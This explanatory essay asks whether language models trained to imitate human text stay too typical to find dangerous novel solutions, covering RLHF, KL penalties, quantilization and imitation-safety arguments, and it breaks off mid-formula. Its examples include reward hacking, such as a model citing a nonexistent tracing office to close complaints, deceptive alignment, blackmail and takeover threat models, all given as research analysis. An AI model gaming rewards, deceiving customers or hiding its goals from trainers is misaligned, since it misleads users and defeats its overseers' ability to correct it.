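# Are Language Models Trained on Human Text Too Typical to Find Dangerously Novel Solutions?

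## What imitation training is, and the claim that it keeps models predictable

A large language model is a computer program that writes text a small piece at a time, using statistical patterns in text that people wrote. To make the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, developers first train a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, to predict how existing documents continue. This is imitation training, which adjusts the weights so that the network gives high probability to what humans wrote or did.

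The typicality argument, made by some researchers, is that a program trained to continue human text will mostly propose what a human would have proposed. On this view, its overseers can predict its behaviour, and it is unlikely to find a dangerous plan that nobody has thought of. Critics reply that developers now go beyond imitation. Developers also reward models for results, draw many answers and keep the best, and leave models to work for hours with tools, and any of this might make a model behave less like a human. A plan that people have already thought of can also do harm.

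### Predicting the next token

A token is a word or a fragment of a word. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the one that comes next. Take the prompt "The jar would not open, so she held the lid under", and suppose a model gives these probabilities to three of the possible continuations:

| Next token | Probability | Loss if the writer used it |
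|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| running | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| moonlight | 0.001 | 6.91 |

The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token the writer used. If the document continues with "hot", the loss is 0.36, and the other rows don't affect it. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make "hot" slightly more probable after the same text, and moves on to the next token. Developers repeat this over an enormous body of text. They call the process pretraining and the resulting model the base model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. To write new text, the program draws a token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

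The training loss is lowest when a model reproduces human habits in their actual proportions. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, explains the principle with a coin that lands heads 17 times in 20. If the coin's chance of heads is p, the probability of that record is 1140 × p¹⁷ × (1 − p)³, which is largest at p = 0.85, the share of heads in the record. Likewise, if 70 writers in 100 would continue a text with "hot", the average loss is lowest when the model gives "hot" a probability of 0.70. A higher probability would increase the loss on the other 30 documents by more than it reduced the loss on the 70. So the best possible predictor, when it writes, also produces rare continuations as rarely as people do. No real network reaches this target exactly, and the data don't directly determine what a model does in situations in which no human has ever written.

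The average loss exceeds its lowest possible value by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. To calculate it, we draw outcomes from the first distribution, divide each outcome's probability under the first by its probability under the second, and average the logarithms of these ratios. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

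Suppose a base model, asked how to open a jar, recommends heating the lid 90% of the time and tapping it 10% of the time, and further training moves it to 50% each. The divergence of the new model from the old is

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats.

If nothing had changed, the divergence would be zero. If the new model recommended tapping every time, it would be ln(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats. The order matters, since measuring the old model's departure from the new one gives 0.37 instead of 0.51. If the new model sometimes recommends something the old model gave zero probability, the divergence is infinite.

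### What later training adds

A base model is awkward to use as an assistant because it may follow a question with a list of similar questions, as documents often do. Supervised fine-tuning addresses this by continuing next-token training on chosen pairs of instructions and good responses. Hanada describes collections of a thousand to about a million pairs. The loss is unchanged, so the model is still learning to imitate text, but from a smaller set of better examples.

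Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds a different training signal, based on which responses people prefer. The RLHF Book, an online textbook, describes three steps: train a model that can follow requests, collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, then optimise the language model against that reward. To provide the preferences, people compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model learns to give each response a score r such that the probability that people prefer it to another response with score r′ is eʳ / (eʳ + eʳ′). For example, a response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred.

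The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of those that score well. In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is now a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible next action, which here is the next token. Hanada points out that the arithmetic stays close to imitation, since the weights move along the same gradient of log-probability as in pretraining, except that each response counts in proportion to its reward. But the model, rather than a person, now writes the text that gains probability. A response that no human ever gave can therefore become the usual one, provided the model produces it at least occasionally and it scores well.

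High scores and good answers can come apart. If developers push too hard on the reward model, the language model may drift into nonsense that happens to score well. This is a case of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers of the score did not intend. Hanada's illustration is an imagined cleaning robot whose reward depends on detecting no trash, and which breaks its own camera. The usual precaution is to subtract a penalty from the reward, so that training maximises

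average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ model before reinforcement learning),

where β sets how tightly the leash holds. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, described all leading language models as reinforcement learning agents that such a penalty ties to a purely predictive policy.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning raises the probability of whatever led to a rewarded result, without prescribing the steps or using human taste to score them. Its main form is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced for replacing the reward model with a program that checks the answer. The reward may be 1 if the final number is right or the code passes its unit tests, and 0 otherwise. This signal is less noisy than human preference, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that successes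 may be rare, and the hard part becomes exploring a huge space of possible responses to find any.

Real pipelines mix these stages. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, with rule-based rewards for accuracy and format, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). The model reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the successor's pipeline, which alternates imitation of selected examples with reinforcement learning. The phrase "trained on human text" therefore applies to nearly every current model and gives little information about the rest of its training, including how much computing power went into reinforcement learning.

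### What a scaffold adds at run time

A finished model still only turns text into probabilities for more text. The program around it, called a scaffold, does everything else. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) describes a scaffold as a procedure that repeatedly calls a fixed model, keeps track of what has happened, and uses earlier answers to choose later queries. The simplest kind, best-of-n, draws n outputs and keeps the one that scores highest. More elaborate scaffolds search through partial solutions and back out of dead ends, connect the model to tools, or have several copies of it work together. Many engineers now call a scaffold a "harness". *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) finds no settled definition of that word, though a harness has at least memory that lasts across calls and tools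 that act on the outside world.

This stage affects which of the model's possible outputs reach the world and how many it produces in a row before a person looks at them, without changing the model's weights.

### Novel and unforeseen

Much of the dispute comes from treating "novel" and "unforeseen" as if they meant the same thing. A solution is *novel* if it is absent from the distribution of human work that the model trained on, or very improbable under it. It is *unforeseen* if the people overseeing the model did not anticipate it.

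Suppose parents promise their daughter a small sum for every book she finishes, and she borrows the thinnest picture books from the library. Her parents didn't foresee this, but it isn't novel, since any teacher could have told them that children do it. If she then writes a story using a plot her parents made up, the story may be new to the world without surprising them.

Novelty also depends on the level of description. The concern here is with new strategies, meaning new kinds of move, plan or proof, rather than new strings of words, which appear on almost any page of text. The standard example of a new strategy is AlphaGo's move 37, a play in the board game Go that human professionals would almost never have chosen.

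### The argument, premise by premise

Set out in full, the typicality argument is a chain:

1. A model trained on human work reproduces the distribution of that work.
2. People can foresee human-typical solutions.
3. The solutions that people can foresee are not the dangerous ones.
4. Later training and use do not change this.

The claim about reproducing human work is the best supported, because it follows from what the loss rewards. Jan Leike and colleagues argued in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) that a good enough imitator of well-behaved people should itself behave well, but that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as the people it imitates. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) sets a slightly higher limit, since a predictor might forecast the work of people more able than any in its data, though still not work beyond any conceivable human's ability.

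Eliezer Yudkowsky objects in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a mistake differs from being prone to it. An actress who knows someone well enough to reproduce their errors on stage need not make those errors herself. Scott Alexander adds in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that prediction describes the process that shaped a model and leaves open what the model computes internally. These points suggest that a model may have more skill than its output shows, which starts to matter once training rewards something other than resemblance to human text. They don't show that a base model's output is unlike human output. The evidence on this premise consists of mathematical theory about prediction and comparisons between model output and human records.

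*When can a mimic surprise you?* states the foreseeability claim most plainly, arguing that under certain conditions, someone who can forecast a model's training data can also forecast the model. The overseer doesn't need to predict every word. A reader who cannot write novels can still judge how often she will enjoy a fantasy novel, and that judgement should carry over to novels from a good mimic. The argument's weakness is that no single overseer has read all of the training data, which includes the work of chemists, burglars and tax lawyers. A solution can therefore be common in the data and still surprise every overseer. Evidence on this could come from expert predictions made in advance and records of what surprised overseers in tests.

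The step from foreseeable to harmless rests on the observation in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) that no human has ever gained total control over humanity. A model that did so would therefore be a very poor imitation of a human. This argument applies to extinction, not to lesser harms. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) treats blackmail by language models as a familiar human strategy and attributes the danger to its speed and scale, without the social frictions that restrain people. Observed incidents and the harmful methods already present in human writing bear most directly on the step from foreseeable to harmless.

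The remaining premise, about later training and use, is the most disputed. Steven Byrnes defends a version of it in *Foom & Doom 2* with figures he offers as a guess. A correct proof of some difficult theorem might have probability 10⁻⁵⁰ in an untrained network, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after RLHF and 30% after RLVR. On a logarithmic scale, pretraining accounts for nearly all of the increase, about 108 nats against fewer than 6 for everything afterwards, so later training looks like favouring some existing patterns over others. The accounting is fair, but it is less reassuring than it looks, because going from 0.1% to 30% means an overseer would see the result in nearly one run in three instead of one in a thousand. Byrnes himself warns that the picture may fail if RLVR grows large enough.

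What the reward measures also matters. In a thought experiment from *When can a mimic surprise you?*, a developer trains a model to write books that persuade a randomly chosen reader. Few human books manage this, and their topics vary widely. The trained model succeeds almost every time by arguing in every book that the sky is blue. Knowing what persuasive human books are like would not have helped anyone predict that. Scaffolds raise a separate difficulty. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that even a system that learned purely by imitation could outdo people once it has fast search, tools and the ability to copy itself. Testing whether the premise still holds requires controlled experiments that compare a model before and after reinforcement learning, accounts of how much training compute that learning receives, and calculations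 of how often repeated sampling produces a rare output.

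## The argument that a good imitator stays within human behaviour

Cohen and Hutter make the most careful case that imitation keeps a model within human limits, but their case covers only one outcome. They argue that an AI system trained purely to imitate people is very unlikely to gain total control over humanity, leaving everyone defenceless, and then cause or allow human extinction.

### Nobody has taken over the world

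The argument starts from the fact that no human has ever controlled all of humanity. Cohen and Hutter add that very few people who gained such control would accept human extinction. An imitator that took control and let humanity die out would therefore imitate people badly in both respects, and would be easy to tell apart from a person. An advanced imitator imitates people well, so it will very probably not do this.

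Most worries about AI grow as systems become more capable, but worries about imitation should shrink, because a better imitator is harder to tell from a person. Cohen and Hutter conclude that anyone who thinks imitation leads to extinction has to defend every step of the argument carefully.

In an online discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, Matthew Barnett accepted the conclusion but called the argument weak. He wrote that nobody has taken over the world because nobody has been able to, so history is no evidence of what people would do if they had the means. Vasco Grilo answered that few people want that much power, and that someone who receives $10 million would rather put it into index funds than gamble on turning it into $10 trillion. Barnett thought plenty of people would take the $10 trillion without anyone's consent if they could, and said he would be surprised if the share were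 below 10%.

Barnett is right about the historical record. An imitator estimates what people do in a given situation, but its data contain no examples of a person who really could seize the world, so its behaviour in that situation would depend on how it generalises. The data do contain many people who wanted enormous power and whose plans fell short, and a faithful imitator's plans would fall short too. The argument therefore supports the view that imitators will be safe because they will lack the ability to seize the world, which is what Barnett himself expects.

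Cohen and Hutter take a similar view of an imitator that writes a story about a superintelligence conquering the world. The human author it imitates doesn't know how to do that, so the character's plan would fail even if someone connected the character's actions to the internet. On this reading, their argument is a special case of the typicality argument, and it holds only while the imitator's abilities stay near those of the people it copies.

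Geoffrey Miller raised a different problem in the same discussion. Some people want most of humanity dead, and a model could imitate them. Grilo replied that such people won't train the most powerful models, which imitate humanity at large. But people other than the trainers may write the prompts. An ideal predictor will seldom write as an extremist unprompted, but it probably will if the prompt reads like the opening of an extremist's notebook. It would still have only that person's abilities, though people do a great deal of harm with ordinary human methods.

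### Whether something inhuman could develop inside an imitator

Cohen and Hutter spend most of their paper on six objections. Most of these involve the same scenario, in which training produces a part of the network that has its own aims and takes over the output.

In 2008, Yudkowsky suggested one way a good imitator might depart from human behaviour. To predict people well, a system sometimes has to decide what to think about, so it might contain an "attention director" whose goal is accurate prediction. Because more resources help with almost any goal, the attention director might try to gain control of humanity to predict better.

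Cohen and Hutter reply that an agent acts on its beliefs about what its actions cause. The attention director's past actions have affected only the calculation it belongs to, at least until that calculation ended and gave a prediction. The simplest belief that fits this experience is that its actions have no effects anywhere else. It may know a lot about the outside world, as it must to predict people, without believing it can change that world.

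To choose between actions, an agent has to work out what would follow from each of them, including those it won't take. Even if an accurate picture of the Earth includes the computer on which the attention director runs, it includes only the action the attention director does take. A link from possible actions to the outside world would be an extra component, and nothing in the attention director's experience requires it.

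This seems right for a model that has only ever predicted fixed text, but it depends heavily on that condition. A model trained by reinforcement learning while sending commands to a real computer reads the results of its commands at every step. That experience would fit badly with the belief that its actions have no outside effects.

Yudkowsky also raised the "rational subroutine" objection, in 2023. It holds that if a system can simulate people working out how to reach a goal, the ability to plan exists somewhere inside it, and that planner may find that the best way to reach its goal is to control people. Cohen and Hutter answer that a planner only produces a plan. It might work out which keystrokes would send the emails and payments needed to manufacture some computers, but no computers will exist until someone types them, and nobody has shown why any part of an imitator would. They add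 that human planning is fairly good and a bit lazy, and that an imitator doesn't need a planner that would seize every available resource, since people don't plan like that.

The point about keystrokes gives little protection now, because a scaffold does type them. The remaining claim is that the model's commands will be ones a person would have given, which holds only as far as the model imitates people accurately.

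Cohen and Hutter adapt an objection called deceptive alignment from 2019 work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. The objection is that part of the network might have a long-term goal of its own and understand that training alters the network to correct bad predictions. This part would have a reason to imitate people faithfully during training, so that training leaves it alone, and to pursue its own goal once people start using the model. Until then, its behaviour would look the same as an honest imitator's.

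Cohen and Hutter doubt that a scheming part of the network would form the beliefs it needs, since nothing it observes implies that it will still exist after the next weight update. They also doubt that it would survive training. To imitate well, the network must have another part that predicts what a person would do. During training, the scheming part only approves that prediction, which is a trivial task, so training would tend to repurpose its weights for something more useful. The scheming part couldn't prevent this, because all it could do instead is make the prediction worse.

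I have less confidence in this reply than in the other two, and Cohen and Hutter themselves say that it isn't a knockdown argument.

A part that only approves is useless but does little damage to the predictions, so the pressure to remove it comes from whatever else the network could do with those weights. The strength of that pressure depends on the network's design, and Cohen and Hutter concede that designs which reuse weights for several purposes complicate the argument. Their stronger point is that Hubinger and colleagues' examples all concern reinforcement learning, so extending the worry to imitators requires a separate argument.

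### What changes when training rewards results

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, has argued for imitation on the grounds that an imitator won't deliberately do anything the person demonstrating the task wouldn't do. He contrasts this with a model trained on reward, which may find very creative ways to get a high reward, some of them harmful.

The word "deliberately" matters because imitators still make mistakes, some of them harmful, but imitation training never reinforces a mistake for getting results. Suppose a parcel company trains one model on transcripts of its complaints staff and rewards another for each complaint it closes within the hour. The imitator will sometimes be curt, as the staff are. The rewarded model may learn that customers stop writing when told that their case is with the Regional Tracing Office, which doesn't exist. If one of the staff once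 tried this, the imitator may do the same about as rarely, whereas the rewarded model can come to use it as its standard reply.

Cohen and Hutter also distinguish imitators from reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term. They consider such agents a real extinction risk because developers train them to be "as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible", and they want regulators to restrict these agents without burdening imitators. Steven Byrnes likewise credits imitation for the good behaviour of current models.

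### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

All of this assumes that an imitator's abilities stay close to human ones. Yudkowsky disputes that assumption in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He supposes that the internet contains a list in which each line gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves, such as "8633, 89, 97". The list's author could multiply 89 by 97 on paper in a minute. A model processes the line from left to right, so it gets 8633 first and has to find the factors to predict the rest. Someone dividing 8633 by each prime in turn would find a factor on the 24th attempt.

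This extra skill lowers the training loss. If the smaller prime always comes first, a model that can factor has a loss of zero on "89". A model that guesses evenly among the 21 two-digit primes has a loss of ln 21, or 3.04. With primes of several hundred digits, a computer can still multiply in an instant, while no published method would recover the factors in a practical time on existing machines. Yudkowsky doesn't expect language models to manage that, but he argues that the loss would keep falling if they did, long after they had become better at factoring than whoever wrote the list.

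Less artificial texts have the same property. A scientist writing the results section of a paper only has to record what the experiment showed. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) gives an example it credits to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in which doctors write case notes on a new disease that none of them understands. A bat farmer comes in with a cough and later develops a fever. The doctors only record this, but a model that reliably predicts the fever must have learned something about how the disease progresses.

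Yudkowsky concludes that a predictor's skill need not stop at the human level. He also concludes that it would be surprising if a predictor thought as humans do, since its task is different from being human.

Even pure imitation of human text could in principle give people a dangerous new ability. If a model that could factor large numbers wrote its own list of products and their factors, the list would look like a human one, and readers would notice nothing unusual. But if a user typed in the product from a stranger's encryption key, followed by a comma, the model would continue the list by supplying the factors, which no person could have done. An overseer who thought of this prompt could still predict the form of the answer.

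### The replies to Yudkowsky

In a long reply to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit agrees that nothing caps a text predictor at human level but rejects Yudkowsky's argument for this. He argues that human brains also learn partly by predicting sensory input, and that with unlimited resources this task would be as hard as predicting the internet. For example, a friend of his who analysed particle collisions for the discovery of the Higgs boson had to predict the combined output of a vast number of collisions and the machines that record them. If a task with no upper limit produced human thinking, the lack of a limit on text prediction doesn't show that language models think differently.

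Kulveit would instead consider what is worth learning for a system with limited resources. Some human mistakes, for example, are systematic, and the most efficient way to predict them is often to carry out the faulty reasoning that leads to them. Others are random and practically impossible to predict. A model with limited computing power may therefore reason like a person on some tasks and quite differently on others, and we can't tell which from the training loss alone.

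Yudkowsky answered that he had claimed only that being an actual human isn't enough to solve the model's task. He was replying to people who think that training on human text can't make a model smarter than the text. Kulveit accepted this conclusion but still held that the original reasoning was invalid. A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* made the related complaint that the argument describes only the training task. The complaint seems fair, since the list of primes refutes the idea of a ceiling but doesn't show how a real model reasons.

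Christiano suggested investigating that question by comparing two ways of using a model to forecast how a news story will turn out. In the first, the model predicts the outcome directly. In the second, it predicts what a person would write while reasoning step by step about the story. If the written reasoning improves the forecast, a good part of the model's ability comes from copying steps that people take, and those steps work for the model for the same reasons that they work for us. Christiano expected each method to do better in some respects, since models also pick up tacit knowledge of news stories that people lack. For the typicality argument, ability that comes from copying human reasoning is more reassuring, because an overseer can follow the steps.

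He also questioned how much we can infer about a model's ability from the difficulty of its task. His example was a game of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which makes the game harder in one sense than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. Yet a player who ignores the encrypted message and picks at random wins a third of the time. You can't infer whether a model can break codes just from knowing that it has been playing this game; you would have to look at its score.

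### How an imitator can outplay everyone it copies

Chess provides such a score. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small language models on game records drawn from a collection of about a billion games on the website Lichess. The models learned only to predict the next character of a record, without being given a board, the rules or any reward for winning. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The researchers rated each model by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

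The models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, well above any player in their training data. The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

The gain came from a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly the program favours the most probable continuations. At a temperature of 1, it draws each move in proportion to its probability. Near zero, it almost always takes the most probable one. The high ratings appeared only at low temperature, as the theory predicts. At a temperature of 1, an ideal imitator of several players makes each move as often as they do on average. If three players find the best move 30%, 40% and 50% of the time, the imitator finds it 40% of the time, and this average can't exceed the best player's 50%. Zhang and colleagues prove this in general, assuming that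 every player is equally likely to have supplied the data for any position.

Always choosing the most probable move is like taking a vote among the human players being imitated. This helps when players make different mistakes, but it can fail when many make the same one. For example, if 40% of players find the best move and the rest split evenly among six blunders, each blunder gets only 10% and the best move is chosen. If the rest all make the same blunder, it gets 60% and is chosen instead.

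| How the other 60% go wrong | Best move, drawing in proportion | Best move, always taking the favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Six different blunders, 10% each | 40% | 100% |
| One shared trap, 60% | 40% | 0% |

Voting removes people's independent mistakes but entrenches the ones they share, which may be why the third model gained nothing. Zhang and colleagues found that players' choices varied less in the games that included stronger players. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random slips. The improvement was concentrated in a few positions. In games played by the model trained on the weakest players, low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions, presumably those where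 a player would often blunder.

The model plays better than its teachers by being more conventional than any of them. At each turn it picks the move it predicts a human would be most likely to play, so it will not play anything like AlphaGo's move 37. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond those of a human expert. This reassurance has a gap, because most chess positions after about move 15 are new. There is no record of what people usually play in them, so the model has to generalise from similar positions.

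*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways besides voting for a model to outperform every source it learned from. The researchers tested them in an invented world, so that the model couldn't already know the answers. They took a pretrained GPT-2, an early language model, and trained it further on paragraphs by simulated experts, each of whom believed some true facts and some false ones. When 100 experts each had only 20% of the facts right, with independent errors, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly, because the false answers were so scattered that the true one was usually the most common.

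In another experiment, each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts but wrote mostly about those. With enough experts, the model again did far better than any of them, because most of the text on each topic came from people who knew it. This requires no new idea either, since a reader gains in the same way by asking a lawyer about law and a cryptographer about codes.

The remaining way is to combine facts that are each known to a different expert. Suppose one expert writes that the capital of Orvane is Tesk, and another that the mayor of Tesk is Ilma Dray. A model that has learned both facts can name the mayor of Orvane's capital, which neither expert could. Imitation can then produce answers that nobody in the data gave. Anyone who knew both facts would find the answer obvious, but an overseer may know only one of them, or neither. This hardly matters for facts about a mayor, but it would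 matter more if the facts came from distant technical fields and combined into something harmful.

### Ideal imitators and deployed models

Cohen and Hutter's argument depends on an imitator that stays faithful in situations its training examples don't cover. *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment*, a post by a supporter of the approach, says the model must keep acting as the person would in new circumstances and over long periods, without developing an optimiser of its own. The post treats these requirements as difficult, unsolved problems of engineering and theory. A low average loss on existing documents doesn't show that a model meets any of them.

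Deployed models have also learned from more than imitation. By 2024, a reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* was calling the abilities of a purely text-predicting model an academic question, because developers were adding synthetic data, RLHF and other methods. Cohen and Hutter's reassurance applies to systems that only imitate, and their warning to long-term planners trained for competence. A model that starts as an imitator and then learns from rewards falls between the two. Developers often use a KL penalty to keep such a model close to its starting point, but Cohen and colleagues proved that staying close to an imperfect imitator doesn't guarantee staying close to what the person being imitated would do.

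## Theory of optimising a reward on top of an imitative model

The KL penalty keeps a model's habits roughly as it learned them by imitation, unless departing from the starting model increases the reward by more than it increases the penalty. In simple cases we can calculate both increases.

### The policy that the penalty aims at

Write π₀(x) for the probability that the starting model gives to an output x, and r(x) for the reward that x earns. The policy π that maximises average reward minus the penalty, β × KL(π ‖ π₀), is

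π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z.

The optimal policy π* multiplies each output's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then divides by Z so that the probabilities add up to 1. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a short proof. For any policy π, the quantity to be maximised equals β × [ln Z − KL(π ‖ π*)]. ln Z is the same for every π. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum is at π = π*.

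Suppose a strange plan has a one-in-a-million probability under the starting model and earns a reward of 1, while everything else earns 0.

| β | Factor exp(1/β) | Plan's probability after training | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.015% | 0.0006 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 2.2% | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% | 13.8 |

Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 changes the plan from a rare answer to the usual one. Always choosing the plan would mean a divergence of ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, and therefore a penalty of 13.8 × β. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 1.38, which is more than the reward of 1. At β = 0.05 it is 0.69, which is less than the reward. The penalty equals the reward at about β = 0.072, and a developer could pick that value without any sign that it is a threshold.

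Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising beliefs given evidence. The starting model is the prior, exp(r(x)/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. Without the penalty there is no prior, and the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output. They point out that this would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration.

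Their reading partly supports the typicality argument, because human habits remain a factor in the result however long training goes on. But strong enough evidence can overcome any nonzero prior. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that an output stays impossible if the starting model gives it exactly zero probability. Language models almost never do this. They may give an output an astronomically small probability, but the exponential factor can be large enough to offset it.

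In the worked example, only the strange plan earned a reward of 1. Suppose instead that ordinary answers with a combined starting probability of 10% also earn a reward of 1. The reward then multiplies the probabilities of the strange plan and these answers by the same factor, so the strange plan's probability can never exceed one in 100,000, however small β becomes. Dymetman proves the general result for pass-or-fail rewards. As β shrinks, the ideal policy approaches the starting model with the failing outputs removed and the passing ones kept in their original proportions. A reward therefore favours strange plans mainly on tasks where ordinary plans fail or score worse, which include the hard problems that developers most want reinforcement learning to solve.

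Real networks may not reach this ideal policy. Dymetman trained a toy model on the 27 possible sequences of three symbols, rewarding the nine in which the first symbol matches the last. The model chose each symbol based only on the one before it, so it could not represent the ideal policy. At β = 0.2 it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one symbol, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on one of them. The ideal policy would have given about half its probability to the other six rewarded sequences. Which rewarded sequences kept their probability depended partly on what the model could easily represent, not just on their proportions in the starting model.

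The penalty also does little to stop a model from dropping behaviour. If a model drops half of its original behaviour, measured by probability, and keeps the rest in the same proportions, its KL divergence from the original is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats. *ARMOR* (2026) reports that as the penalty grew stronger, the trained model's divergence from the original fell sharply, but the original's divergence from the trained model fell much more slowly, because the trained model had lost some of the original's ways of reasoning. A small KL divergence from the original is therefore evidence that the trained model seldom does what the original would hardly ever have done, but much weaker evidence that it still has the original's variety.

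### Rare outputs with extreme scores

The KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small even when a model departs wildly from its starting point, provided it does so rarely. Suppose a reward model mistakenly gives a garbled reply 10,000 points, and the starting model writes that reply one time in a million. Raising its frequency to one in a thousand adds about 0.006 nats to the divergence and 10 points to the average reward, and the other 999 replies in every thousand can stay as they were.

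Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if errors in the reward are heavy-tailed (roughly, enormous errors are not much rarer than large ones), some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward while diverging very little from the starting model and being no more useful than it. If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to real quality, relaxing the penalty on divergence improves real quality.

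Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, whose scores appeared mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token strings with unusually high scores. The best one they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of replies would have added 13 nats of KL divergence while raising the average reward by less than 0.03. A bounded reward, such as the 0 or 1 in much of RLVR, rules out this failure because no single output can earn an enormous score. It doesn't rule out the strange plan in the worked example, because that plan earned a reward of only 1.

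### Limiting every action separately

Quantilization, a proposal by the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor, puts a limit on each action instead of on the average. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by how well they are expected to achieve the goal, keeps the top fraction q by probability, and picks from those at random. The base distribution might be the actions a person would take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, presents the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a machine that always takes the highest-scoring action.

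Its guarantee takes one line to prove. Discarding all but the top fraction q multiplies the probability of each remaining action by 1/q, so expected harm can grow by at most the same factor:

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the base distribution.

Choosing from the top 10% can multiply expected harm by at most 10, and choosing from the top 1% by at most 100. These limits hold even if nobody knows which actions are harmful, provided that harm is never counted as negative, so good side effects can't offset it.

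A limit on KL divergence gives much weaker protection than a quantilizer. A quantilizer that chooses from the top 1% has a divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, from its base. If people carry out some disastrous plan one time in a million, this quantilizer will do so at most one time in 10,000. A policy limited only by a maximum divergence of 4.6 nats could do so 38% of the time.

Ryan Carey's post *when to use quantilization* explains that, under Taylor's assumptions, no strategy has a better worst-case guarantee than quantilization. These demanding assumptions require that the people who supply the base distribution have put everything that matters into either the stated goal or their own behaviour, and that doing a task only somewhat better than they do is still worthwhile. If actions can have unlimited hidden benefits as well as unlimited hidden harms, only plain imitation keeps any guarantee.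 Repetition also weakens the guarantee, because choosing from the top 10% three times in a row can make a particular sequence up to 1,000 times more likely than under the base distribution.

The base distribution also has to match what people would do, but developers only have a model that estimates this. If that model gives a probability of one in a thousand to something no person would ever do, a quantilizer that chooses from its top 1% may do it one time in ten.

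### What an ideal imitator can't rule out

Cohen and colleagues studied this gap between the person and the imitator. Imitation training keeps the person's divergence from the imitator small, and the KL penalty keeps the trained policy's divergence from the imitator small. Together these don't guarantee that the policy stays close to the person, because KL divergences don't add up like distances. Suppose a person never wires money to strangers and the imitator does so one time in a thousand. The person's divergence from the imitator is only 0.001 nats. A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person.

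A better imitator might give such actions almost no probability. Cohen and colleagues considered roughly the best imitator that theory can describe, a Bayesian learner that treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about how the person behaves. Before seeing any data, it gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler hypotheses get more weight. It then shifts weight towards programs that predict the person well. This is Solomonoff induction, which no real computer can carry out exactly.

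Any program that predicts the person accurately has a variant with one added instruction, which is to do whatever earns the most reward from the moment a certain event E happens. Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data favours one over the other. If the added instruction takes Δ bits, the variant has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. The same is true for every other program the imitator considers. When E happens, the imitator must therefore give at least that share of its probability to pure reward-seeking, even if the people it learned from would never behave that way.

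A policy that has learned to seek reward can take up this share. Its divergence from the imitator is at most Δ bits, where a nat is about 1.44 bits, and this covers everything it does afterwards, however long it runs. The theorem states the cost as

KL(π ‖ ξ) < K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(x)) + d bits.

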